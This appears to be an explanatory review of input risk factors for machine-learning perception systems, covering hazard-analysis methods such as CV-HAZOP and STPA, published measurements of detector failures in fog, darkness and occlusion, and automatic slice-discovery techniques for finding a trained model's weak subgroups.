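# Input risk factors in machine learning systems: finding, describing and covering them with data

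## What is an input risk factor?

An input risk factor is a property of the inputs to a machine learning system that raises the expected harm from the system's errors. Fog is one for vehicle cameras because the software misses more objects in it, and a missed object can mean a collision. Glare, darkness and a half-hidden road sign are others. Developers usually judge a learned system by its average performance over a large set of test examples, which can be good even when the error rate is very high in a condition that few of those examples show. Engineers who know about these conditions can collect data for them, test the system in them, or keep it from operating in them.

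Much of the work comes from road-vehicle and aviation safety, and its vocabulary is still unsettled. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends two older vehicle-safety standards to AI. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define the common terms for a series of standards. It became a registered project only on 7 October 2026.

### Learned components and their input spaces

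A learned model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes such a model as a mapping f: X → Y that a learning algorithm constructs from training data. X is the input space, the set of all inputs the model could receive, and Y is the set of outputs it could return. A learned component is the larger unit that engineers install, consisting of one or more models, the hardware and software that run them, and any steps that prepare the inputs or process the outputs.

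A model that has stopped learning gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so its errors, as Pai points out, are systematic. If it misses the stop sign in an image, it will miss the sign in that image every time. Chance affects only which inputs the model receives. The errors have fixed places in the input space, so engineers need to find those places. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which makes it impossible to check every input. Engineers therefore need a coarser description of the space.

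In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) gives two such descriptions for a worked example written for BSI, the British standards body. The component is a camera-based traffic sign detector on an automated vehicle, and stop signs are the main concern. Preprocessing evens out the lighting in each video frame, removes noise and resizes the image. The detector then draws a box around each sign and assigns it a type, and the vehicle combines the result with other information before deciding whether to brake.

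The semantic input space describes what this detector may receive in terms of weather, roads, signs and the things that hide them, as in "a stop sign behind a hedge in light rain". The syntactic input space describes the same inputs as data, by image size, resolution and sensor characteristics. A new camera changes the syntactic description but not the semantic one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) similarly distinguishes the distribution of pixels or laser points that a model receives from the distribution that people describe through weather, road features and traffic. It adds that a change in the distribution people describe also shifts the distribution of pixels or laser points. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, shows one way to connect the two spaces. It represents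 a set of stated operating conditions as the set of all images that comply with them.

Most of the risk factors that engineers list are semantic, because a team can go out and look for conditions such as fog. There are also syntactic risk factors, such as sensor noise and dead pixels, which Hawkins mentions as grounds for rejecting an image before it reaches the detector.

### Factors, levels and cells

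Hawkins lists six features of the operating environment over which the stop-sign detector has to keep up its performance, and calls the list simplified.

| Factor | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
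| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

Each row of the table is a factor, and each value in the row is a level. For example, fog is a factor and medium fog is one of its levels. A cell combines one level from every factor, such as low rain, no fog, no glare, dark, 10% obscured and undamaged. The table gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 possible cells. A slice is any subset of inputs that share a property, which developers pick out to report its errors separately from the average. All frames with high fog form a slice, which spans 432 cells.

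The input distribution gives the probability that each input, and so each cell, occurs in use. "High fog occurs in 1% of frames" describes part of this distribution. The probabilities of the individual levels are not enough to calculate the probability of a cell, because the factors depend on one another. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives examples of this dependence: heavy rain limits visibility, and fog is more likely in the morning and evening than at midday. Suppose 1% of frames have high fog and 20% are dark. If the two were independent, 0.2% of frames would be both. If half the foggy frames are dark, 0.5% of frames are both, and multiplying the two probabilities underestimates the combination by more than half.

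The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function. An ODD for the sign detector's vehicle might permit driving only up to a certain level of fog. Risk factors can still lie inside the ODD, since a system designed to work in medium fog may still fail in it.

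The same standard uses a term similar to "risk factor". A "triggering condition" is a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* gives a simpler example, an occluded traffic sign. The two terms overlap, but a risk factor may also make errors more serious without causing any. ISO calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established its effect. Similarly, the six rows of Hawkins's table are well-chosen candidates until someone measures the detector's errors at each level, since they come from an examination of the operating environment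 and a general understanding of where the learning method is fragile.

### Rare, hard and costly

ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, make this the expected value of a cost. Pai writes a model's failure probability as a sum over the input space, in which each input contributes its probability if the model gets it wrong and nothing if the model gets it right. Grouping the inputs by cell and attaching a cost to the errors gives

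H = Σ p(c) · e(c) · k(c)

where the sum runs over all cells c. Here p(c) is the probability that an input falls in the cell, e(c) is the component's error rate there, and k(c) is the average cost of an error there. H is the expected harm per input. The stop-sign detector makes two kinds of error with different consequences: a missed sign may send the car through a junction, while a sign that does not exist may make it brake and invite a collision from behind. An analyst would compute the sum for each kind and add the results.

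People often confuse the three terms, calling a condition "difficult" when they mean unusual, or "critical" when they mean difficult. A rare condition has a small p(c). Many conditions are rarer still in driving datasets. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that clear daytime scenes dominate the large datasets and that adverse weather is comparatively under-represented. Rarity can make a condition difficult. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that where the training data contain few or no examples, the model's outputs depend on the assumptions built into the learning method, which may be wrong. But a rare condition can also be easy, such as a pink lorry parked well clear of a stop sign.

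A hard condition has a large e(c). In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and ran five detection models on the simulated camera images. They varied five weather and sun settings at three levels each, with four degrees of occlusion, for a total of 972 combinations. Fog and a low sun, including a sun below the horizon, degraded detection the most. Darkness is a common condition as well as a hard one.

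The same study contains an example of a condition that makes errors more serious. With a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. If the road is still wet an hour after the rain has ended, the sign is just as legible and e(c) may barely change, but detecting the sign from 40 metres away, which is early enough on a dry road, is now too late. Scoring test images only as right or wrong would miss this difference. Varshney and Alemzadeh make the general point that the harm from an error can depend on the input, and can be severe enough to be a safety matter in only some parts of the input space.

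An average error rate can hide a condition that is rare and hard. In a hypothetical example, heavy fog occurs in 1% of frames, and a detector's error rate is 30% in fog and 2% elsewhere. The average is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0228, or 2.28%, which is close to the 2% for ordinary frames even though the detector fails fifteen times as often in fog. If it failed on every foggy frame, the average would still be only 2.98%. An update that raised the error rate in fog to 50% and lowered it elsewhere to 1.7% would reduce the average to 2.18%, so a developer who looked only at the average would release it.

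Fog's share of the expected harm depends on how harmful errors in fog are compared with other errors. If all errors are equally harmful, fog accounts for 13% of the expected harm, and lowering the error rate in ordinary conditions from 2% to 1.6% would reduce harm more than removing every error in fog. If an error in fog is ten times as harmful, fog accounts for 60%.

Per-frame error rates understate how much the danger grows when a detector gets worse. A vehicle sees each sign in many frames, and it endangers people when it misses the sign in all the frames that matter. If five failures in a row mean a missed sign, and frames fail independently, the vehicle misses about one sign in 300 million at a 2% error rate and about one in 400 at 30%. Successive frames in the same fog bank share a cause of failure, so the true rate in fog is probably higher than even one in 400.

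The average also depends on what the test set contains. This detector would have an error rate of 2% on a test set with no heavy fog, and 4.8% on one with fog in a tenth of its images. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution of a task as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation.

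### Why the model matters

Of the three terms, e(c) belongs to the model as much as to the weather. The best evidence is an experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They took 7,481 road images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and edited them to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, in nine intensities from 0 to 1 and in combinations of up to three. This gave 4,201 weather settings over the same traffic. They then ran three widely used vehicle detectors on all of them and asked where each reached an F1 score of 0.65. (F1 combines missed vehicles and false detections into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.)

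The detectors disagreed at 2,626 of the settings, or 62.5%. In clear weather YOLO11s was the best of them, with 0.782, against 0.734 for Faster R-CNN and 0.699 for RT-DETR-L. At medium fog and the lowest light it was the only one to fall short:

| Detector | Clear weather | Fog 0.5, low light 1.0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 0.139 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 0.071 |
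| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The same fog and darkness on the same roads cost one detector more than four times as much as another.

Part of the disagreement behind the 62.5% figure reflects a weaker detector, because RT-DETR-L starts only slightly above the required score and small losses push it under. To test for this, Li and colleagues predicted one detector's passes and failures from another's measurements, and 34.5% of the predictions were wrong. A response surface shared by all three detectors, shifted up or down to suit each one, still gave 12.3% wrong predictions, compared with about 1% from a detector's own measurements. Differences in general quality therefore explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Li and colleagues used synthetic weather and leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on new routes.

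Replacing YOLO11s with Faster R-CNN would add 28 settings in which the detector meets the requirement and remove 769. Retraining a single model can also change which settings meet the requirement. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that drone detectors trained on foggy images had steadier precision as the fog thickened, and that the match between training images and test conditions mattered more than model size. Retraining can reduce a factor's effect until it no longer matters at the levels that occur in use.

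It will not always shrink that far. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), training on fog improved a detector's results in fog and slightly worsened them in clear skies, but its score still fell from 0.515 in clear air to 0.093 in the densest fog. Some of the difficulty is physical, because retraining cannot recover detail that never reached the camera. In the fog model that Li and colleagues use, only about 5% of the light from an object 50 metres away gets through when the fog is at full intensity.

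Updating a model can also introduce new risk factors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls an input a "negative flip" if an old image classifier got it right and its replacement gets it wrong, which can happen even when average accuracy rises. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) applies the idea to language models and defines a rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that become wrong in the new version. If flips are concentrated in one slice of inputs, such as signs with minor damage, rather than spread evenly, the new version has a risk factor that the old one lacked, and it can't be detected from error rates measured on the old version.

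## How do experts find risk factors before data are collected?

Experts can list candidate risk factors before anyone has recorded an image or trained a model. They need a description of the system and a procedure for asking, point by point, what could go wrong. Safety engineers have several such procedures, including hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which researchers have used to list conditions and then followed up with measurements on camera images.

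HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. Its central assumption is that a problem can arise only where something deviates from the design intent (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*). A team of experts divides the system into parts, lists the properties of each part, and combines every property with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". In a chemical plant, the team might combine "more" with "flow" and ask what happens if too much liquid enters a tank. For each pair, the team writes down the consequences, possible causes and countermeasures.

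### From the light source to the algorithm

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied HAZOP to computer vision. They also considered two other standard methods: failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. They chose HAZOP because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because its guide words give people ideas.

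Computer vision in general has no equivalent of the drawings that show what should flow where in a chemical plant, so the team modeled the flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and bounces off one or more objects until some of it reaches the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is any circumstance that causes a loss of information along this route, and the team assigned each hazard to the place where the loss first occurs.

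The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Together they have 52 parameters, which for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The team used the seven standard guide words and added ten for space and time, such as "in front of / behind" and "faster / slower". Pairing each parameter with each guide word gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations.

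One of these combinations joins the location "light sources", the parameter "intensity" and the guide word "more". The experts took it to mean a light source that shines more strongly than expected. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is overexposure of the objects it falls on. This is entry 125 in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. An engineer working on a stop-sign detector might rewrite it as "low sun shining straight onto the sign" and divide it into levels. Other guide words lead from the same parameter to quite different hazards:

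| Guide word | Meaning for the intensity of a light source | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | The source is off | Underexposure, if no other source is on |
| More | The source is too strong | Overexposure of lit objects |
| As well as | Strong and weak sources are mixed | The strong source outshines the weak one, which the algorithm may miss |
| Temporal periodic | The source flickers out of step with the camera's exposure | Brightness varies from one image to the next |

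People might well leave the condition in the last row out of a list written from memory. The procedure also produces entries that are useless on a road, such as relativistic effects, which the experts reached by combining "faster" with the position of a light source. For a few combinations, the checklist contains only the word "MISSING".

The work took a year. At least three authors covered each location, and the contributors worked in parallel before comparing their results. They produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because they found several meanings for some combinations, although they found none for others.

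### A test on stereo vision

Anyone using such a general list first has to narrow it to a specific task. Zendel and colleagues chose stereo vision, in which an algorithm uses how far each point shifts between two cameras' images to calculate its distance. To keep the exercise small, they used greyscale images, assumed perfectly synchronised cameras and ignored earlier frames, which removed many time-related entries. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 289 relevant and 552 not applicable. They could not decide about the other 106 from the test images alone.

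The experts then looked for each relevant hazard in three public datasets and roughly outlined the area of the image in which they saw it. Two of the datasets, both called Middlebury, show indoor scenes. The third is KITTI, the driving dataset. Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if its shift was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no answer. They compared the error rates inside four masks:

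- "shape", the area that the experts had outlined;
- "box", a rectangle of the same size, centred on the same point;
- "rand", the same rectangle at a random position;
- "all", the whole image apart from a strip at the left edge.

The error ratio in the table is the error rate in "shape" divided by the error rate in "all".

| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Pixels with a known true value, all / shape | Error ratio across the six algorithms |
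|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 95.9% / 92.5% | 1.15 to 1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 96.9% / 91.2% | 1.47 to 1.97 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 45.7% / 37.4% | 1.05 to 2.23 |

Even KITTI, which has the most images and the least controlled conditions, contained only about a quarter of the 289 relevant hazards. Most of the hazards the experts found were overexposure, underexposure, occlusion, or surfaces with too little texture to match. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor, and several light sources acting together.

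All eighteen error ratios are above 1, and their median is 1.63. Random rectangles gave about the same error rates as whole images, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. Rectangles centred on the hazards were nearly as difficult as the outlines themselves. The drop in performance is statistically significant, according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023), a dissertation that brings this line of work together.

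The KITTI ratios vary the most and are based on the weakest data. The true distances came from a laser scanner. Reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials interfere with lasers as well as cameras, so the true values were sparsest in the areas where they were needed for the test. All six algorithms use hand-written rules, so the result may not hold for learned models.

Another weakness of the design is that the experts drew their outlines with the images in front of them. The experiment shows that people who use the checklist can point to areas where algorithms do badly. Testing whether the checklist led them to hazards they would otherwise have overlooked would require a second group of experts working without it.

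### WildDash and learned models

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) built the *WildDash* test set to find out whether a learned model can cope with visual hazards if its training images contain enough of them. The task was semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. They went through the CV-HAZOP list again, rewrote the entries that applied, and grouped them into ten clusters: blur, covered road surfaces, lens distortion, a visible car bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as fog or rain, interference from the windscreen, and unusual variants of an object. They had hoped to test each hazard separately, but real recordings contain too few examples, and the cause of a problem is often unclear from the image. Blur, for example, can come from motion or poor focus.

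The images came from dashcam videos recorded all over the world. The team selected about 1,800 frames, kept 70 for a public set and 141 for a hidden benchmark, and rated every cluster in every frame as absent, low or high. They added 15 frames that lie outside the task, including an aquarium and an upside-down street, to test whether a model's confidence falls on such images.

The score was the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes, with 100 being perfect. A model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset from German and Swiss cities, scored 63.8 on Cityscapes images and 15.4 on the WildDash benchmark. Much of that fall may come from unfamiliar countries and cameras, so comparisons within WildDash are more informative. A model trained on 18,000 images from the more varied Mapillary Vistas dataset scored 32.2 on WildDash frames without overexposure and 17.0 on heavily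 overexposed frames. For underexposure, the score fell from 31.5 to 20.8.

The smaller effects in the study are less trustworthy, because of how Zendel and colleagues calculated them:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

Here "none", "low" and "high" are the model's scores on frames with that severity of the hazard. The score for "low" appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction can never exceed 1 and the impact can never be negative. The formula therefore counts random differences between the three scores as harm. For example, it gives occlusion an impact of 5%, even though the model scored higher on frames with a lot of occlusion (30.4) than on frames without it (26.4).

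Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, kept the measure but added a significance test. They also enlarged the dataset to 5,032 scenes. The models now had to separate individual vehicles and people as well as label pixels, and the new score, panoptic quality, combines how well the outlines fit with how many objects the model finds. One model learned only from Mapillary Vistas. A second started from the first and trained further on a mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2 images. The team measured the losses of both on a hidden benchmark of 776 frames. For the first model, seven of the ten hazards had a significant effect:

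| Hazard | Share of the whole dataset with high severity | Loss, first model | Loss, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered road surface | 10.6% | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Particles | 1.9% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Windscreen interference | 4.1% | 28.7% | 26.3% |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| Blur | 6.0% | 22.6% | 15.5% |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Occlusion | 41.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% |

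This is better evidence for the expert list than the stereo test, because it covers learned models and several hundred varied scenes. Further training at least halved the loss for four of the seven hazards, but lowered panoptic quality on ordinary Mapillary images by one point (34.1 instead of 35.1). The loss from windscreen interference hardly fell. The dataset had too few examples to draw conclusions about lens distortion, which was severe in only 0.1% of frames, or about unusual variants of an object.

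How much a condition lowers performance depends on the model. On the public leaderboard of WildDash, particles lowered one algorithm's score by 22% and another's by 42%, while covered roads lowered scores by 9% to 23%. Experts can list both conditions in advance, but these differences only appear in the errors of a trained model.

### A second sensor with the same weaknesses

Many automated vehicles carry a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, partly as a backup for when cameras fail. The laser scanner's difficulties in KITTI suggest that this backup does not always work. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) extended the earlier HAZOP to look for such cases. They gave the laser emitter its own location and added two parameters for the step that combines single distance measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Five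 experts identified 136 LiDAR hazards and linked each to an existing entry for stereo vision.

They then turned to A2D2, a driving dataset with both kinds of sensor. Image classifiers trained on the WildDash 2 hazard labels searched about 41,000 camera frames for overexposure, particles and underexposure and picked out 3,455. People checked the LiDAR data for each of these by hand. After removing the classifiers' false alarms, the results were:

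| Hazard in the camera image | Frames | LiDAR data degraded | Strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 623 | 68% | 29% |
| Underexposure | 94 | 55% | 15% |
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 8% | 0.1% |

Many of the particles were spray from cars on wet motorways, which hid the road and other vehicles from the laser too. Overexposure occurred mostly in bright sky, where a LiDAR has nothing to measure. An engineer who multiplied the two sensors' failure rates, as if they were independent, would underestimate the danger of spray but make a much smaller mistake about overexposure. The study doesn't show how large the underestimate would be, because the team checked only frames in which the camera had a problem and didn't count how often the LiDAR data were degraded in ordinary frames.

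Laboratory tests with one low-cost LiDAR confirmed several entries. When the team placed a glass jug about 2.5 metres from the sensor, 99% of the points in its direction missed its surface, and on average they lay 1.7 metres behind it. Reflectors facing the sensor returned a tenth of the expected points. Infrared lamps had no noticeable effect when they shone on a test object, but they left gaps in the data when they pointed at the sensor.

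### Triggering conditions and control actions

CV-HAZOP follows effects only as far as a loss of information. Under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that defines triggering conditions, engineers should follow them as far as the vehicle. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* describes how a triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, called a functional insufficiency. The component then gives a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour. For example, a vehicle drives past an unfamiliar sign ordering it to stop because the network has never trained on similar signs and fails to recognise it. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also means "stop", the output is wrong but does not lead to hazardous behaviour.

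According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers first specify the system, then search systematically for insufficiencies in the specification and implementation, and finally identify the conditions that trigger them. After release, they have to keep monitoring the vehicles on the road. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers start from the ODD, turn its triggering conditions into test scenarios, and make those scenarios concrete enough to run. ISO 21448 sets out what engineers must look for, and HAZOP is one method they can use to find it.

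The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the component. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions*, applied the standard to a trajectory planner, the software that computes a car's path, for use on German motorways. They assumed that the planner always receives accurate maps and a complete list of the relevant objects around the car. These assumptions exclude fog and glare from the analysis, but road friction and side wind remain because the planner uses estimates of both. Someone else has to analyse the camera, and both analyses can miss a condition if each team assumes that the other has covered it.

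Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that keep a system under control. An analyst draws the control loop, picks a command such as "brake", and asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, or to give it too early or too late. The analyst then looks for causes. For example, a car may brake too late for a stop sign because its detector misses the sign in fog, or because a wet road lengthens its stopping distance. An analyst using CV-HAZOP would find the fog but could easily miss the wet road, which need not remove any information from the image. STPA is thus the more natural way to find conditions that make errors more harmful without making them more frequent.

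STPA also has drawbacks. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain. Some of the causes an STPA identifies are also not properties of the input. Conrad and Schildbach note that some of the triggering conditions proposed in an earlier STPA study of a lane-keeping system do not seem to fit ISO's definition.

Qi and colleagues adapted HAZOP to learned components by applying it to the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the layers inside the model. They added guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which covers interference by an attacker. Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" in the data flow from the camera leads to an erratic path. In the development process, human labelling mistakes cause a "wrong label", which leads to low accuracy.

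This variant covers hazards that CV-HAZOP leaves out, such as mislabelled training images. However, its entries describe why a model might be weak without specifying which inputs would reveal the weakness. An entry such as "low prediction accuracy" therefore doesn't show what data to collect. Qi and colleagues illustrate the method on the robot but do not measure whether the hazards they list make its detector worse, so there is less evidence for the method than for CV-HAZOP.

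### Hazard analysis with language models

A year of expert work is expensive, and safety teams have begun to give some of it to language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects the results so far. In a test of four leading models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they generated made sense. Experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's answers. Models were adequate at imagining hazards but struggled to assess risk with numbers. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

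Software can filter out some of the invented hazards by testing them in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write scenarios as structured files and a simulator runs them. A scenario counts as a triggering condition only if the simulated vehicle or robot violates a safety constraint. The files lay out each scene on a coarse grid, which suits conditions such as clutter, occlusion and narrow passages, but not glare or a dirty lens, which would need realistic images.

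Hazards that a model leaves out are harder to deal with, because a reviewer has nothing to correct. Siddique argues that an AI draft can also narrow what the reviewer thinks of. In Siddique's hypothetical example, a model drafts the analysis of a robot that cares for elderly people at home. The draft focuses on mechanical failure and collisions, and leaves out how a person with dementia might interact with the robot. Engineers who start from this draft tend to think within its categories. They spend most of their time checking the listed hazards, and they doubt any hazard they think of that the model did not list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

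Suppose an expert working alone finds 70% of the hazards, and a model independently finds 50%. Their combined list contains 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. If reading the model's draft first lowers the expert's own share to 40%, the combined list contains 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, no more than the expert would have found alone.

Siddique's case is mainly theoretical. The figure of 60% to 70% for time spent on checking is an estimate, and the experimental support comes from other kinds of work. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The remedy takes little extra work. The experts and the model can produce separate lists for someone to merge, much as the CV-HAZOP contributors did among themselves, or the experts can finish their own list before asking the model what they have missed.

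## How are risk factors found in a trained model's errors?

Experts can list risk factors such as fog and glare before anyone trains a model, but some weaknesses only arise in training. A model may learn to rely on something in its training data that has little to do with the task, and then fail wherever that thing is missing. Developers therefore also search for risk factors in the trained model's errors.

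### Hidden stratification

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.87. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

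A radiologist then looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Labelling the test cases by whether they showed a drain split the result in two:

| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
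| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The network had partly learned to detect the drain, which is the treatment for pneumothorax. Patients without a drain still need treatment, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so this slice has a high error rate and each error can do serious harm. The problem was not visible in the overall score because four cases in five had a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a labelled class contains unlabelled groups and the model does much worse on some of them. They also found it in a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. A radiologist could have listed subtle fractures as a risk factor in advance. The missing drain is harder to foresee because a drain is not a sign of the disease, so someone listing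 what makes a collapsed lung hard to see has no reason to think of it.

Finding such groups by eye takes a specialist a lot of time, and rare ones may be overlooked. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also used a simple clustering algorithm to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a dataset of shoulder, arm and hand X-rays, however, the clusters hardly separated the groups that a radiologist had already identified.

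### Automatic slice discovery

Slice discovery algorithms automate this search. Many later methods follow the procedure in *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) or were designed in reaction to it.

1. **Embed.** A separate network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. Domino uses networks trained on pairs of images and text, which can embed phrases in the same way.
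2. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups images that are alike in content and on which the model makes the same kind of error.
3. **Describe.** The algorithm averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase whose embedding fits the difference best. Without the subtraction, every cluster of stop signs might simply come out as "stop sign".
4. **Test.** Domino stops at the description. The user then has to find new images that match it and measure the model's errors on them.

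Clustering has to use both kinds of information. As *AIA²* (2026) explains, clustering by content alone ignores how the model behaves, and clustering by predictions alone mixes unrelated inputs. Domino combines them by choosing the slices that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

where i runs over the images and j over the slices, zᵢ is an image's embedding, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. If γ is 0, only content matters. A larger γ gives slices whose errors are more alike, at the risk of mixing images that have little else in common.

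Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak slices, in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security.

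Some risk factors are missed because of the embedding. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn during training to ignore variation irrelevant to their task. Differences in how a machine took an image may therefore barely show in the embedding, even when they cause errors.

### Methods built on vision-language models

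Newer methods often begin with a hypothesis in words and then look for images that fit it. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model what might make a task difficult. A vision-language model also describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring patterns into further hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each hypothesis fits every object in the dataset, from 0 to 1. They keep a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. They dropped "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend.

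To test GH-ESD, three researchers sorted the failures of five models on about 12,000 images into 42 kinds, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. The main score, precision at 10, is the share of a proposed slice's ten top-ranked objects that belong to the matching expert-defined slice. For object detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the best earlier method, *HiBug2* (2025), scored 0.63. HiBug2 gives objects tags such as "occluded" and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% related to a failure that the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 slices.

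Most of this success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses that it wrote from the task description alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn from the images alone. The benchmark may favour such knowledge because its slices are failures that experts recognised and described. Zhang and colleagues also replaced all errors outside those slices with correct answers, so their method did not have to distinguish patterns from unexplained mistakes, as it would have to in practice.

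A weakness like the missing drain is easier to find by starting from the model's errors. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) calculate the difference between the average embeddings of correctly and wrongly classified images, retrieve the sentences from radiology reports that best match this difference, and ask GPT-4o to propose causes. For pneumothorax, the sentences mentioned chest tubes, and the method recovered the weakness that the radiologist had found by hand. Researchers had written about this shortcut for years, so GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of it.

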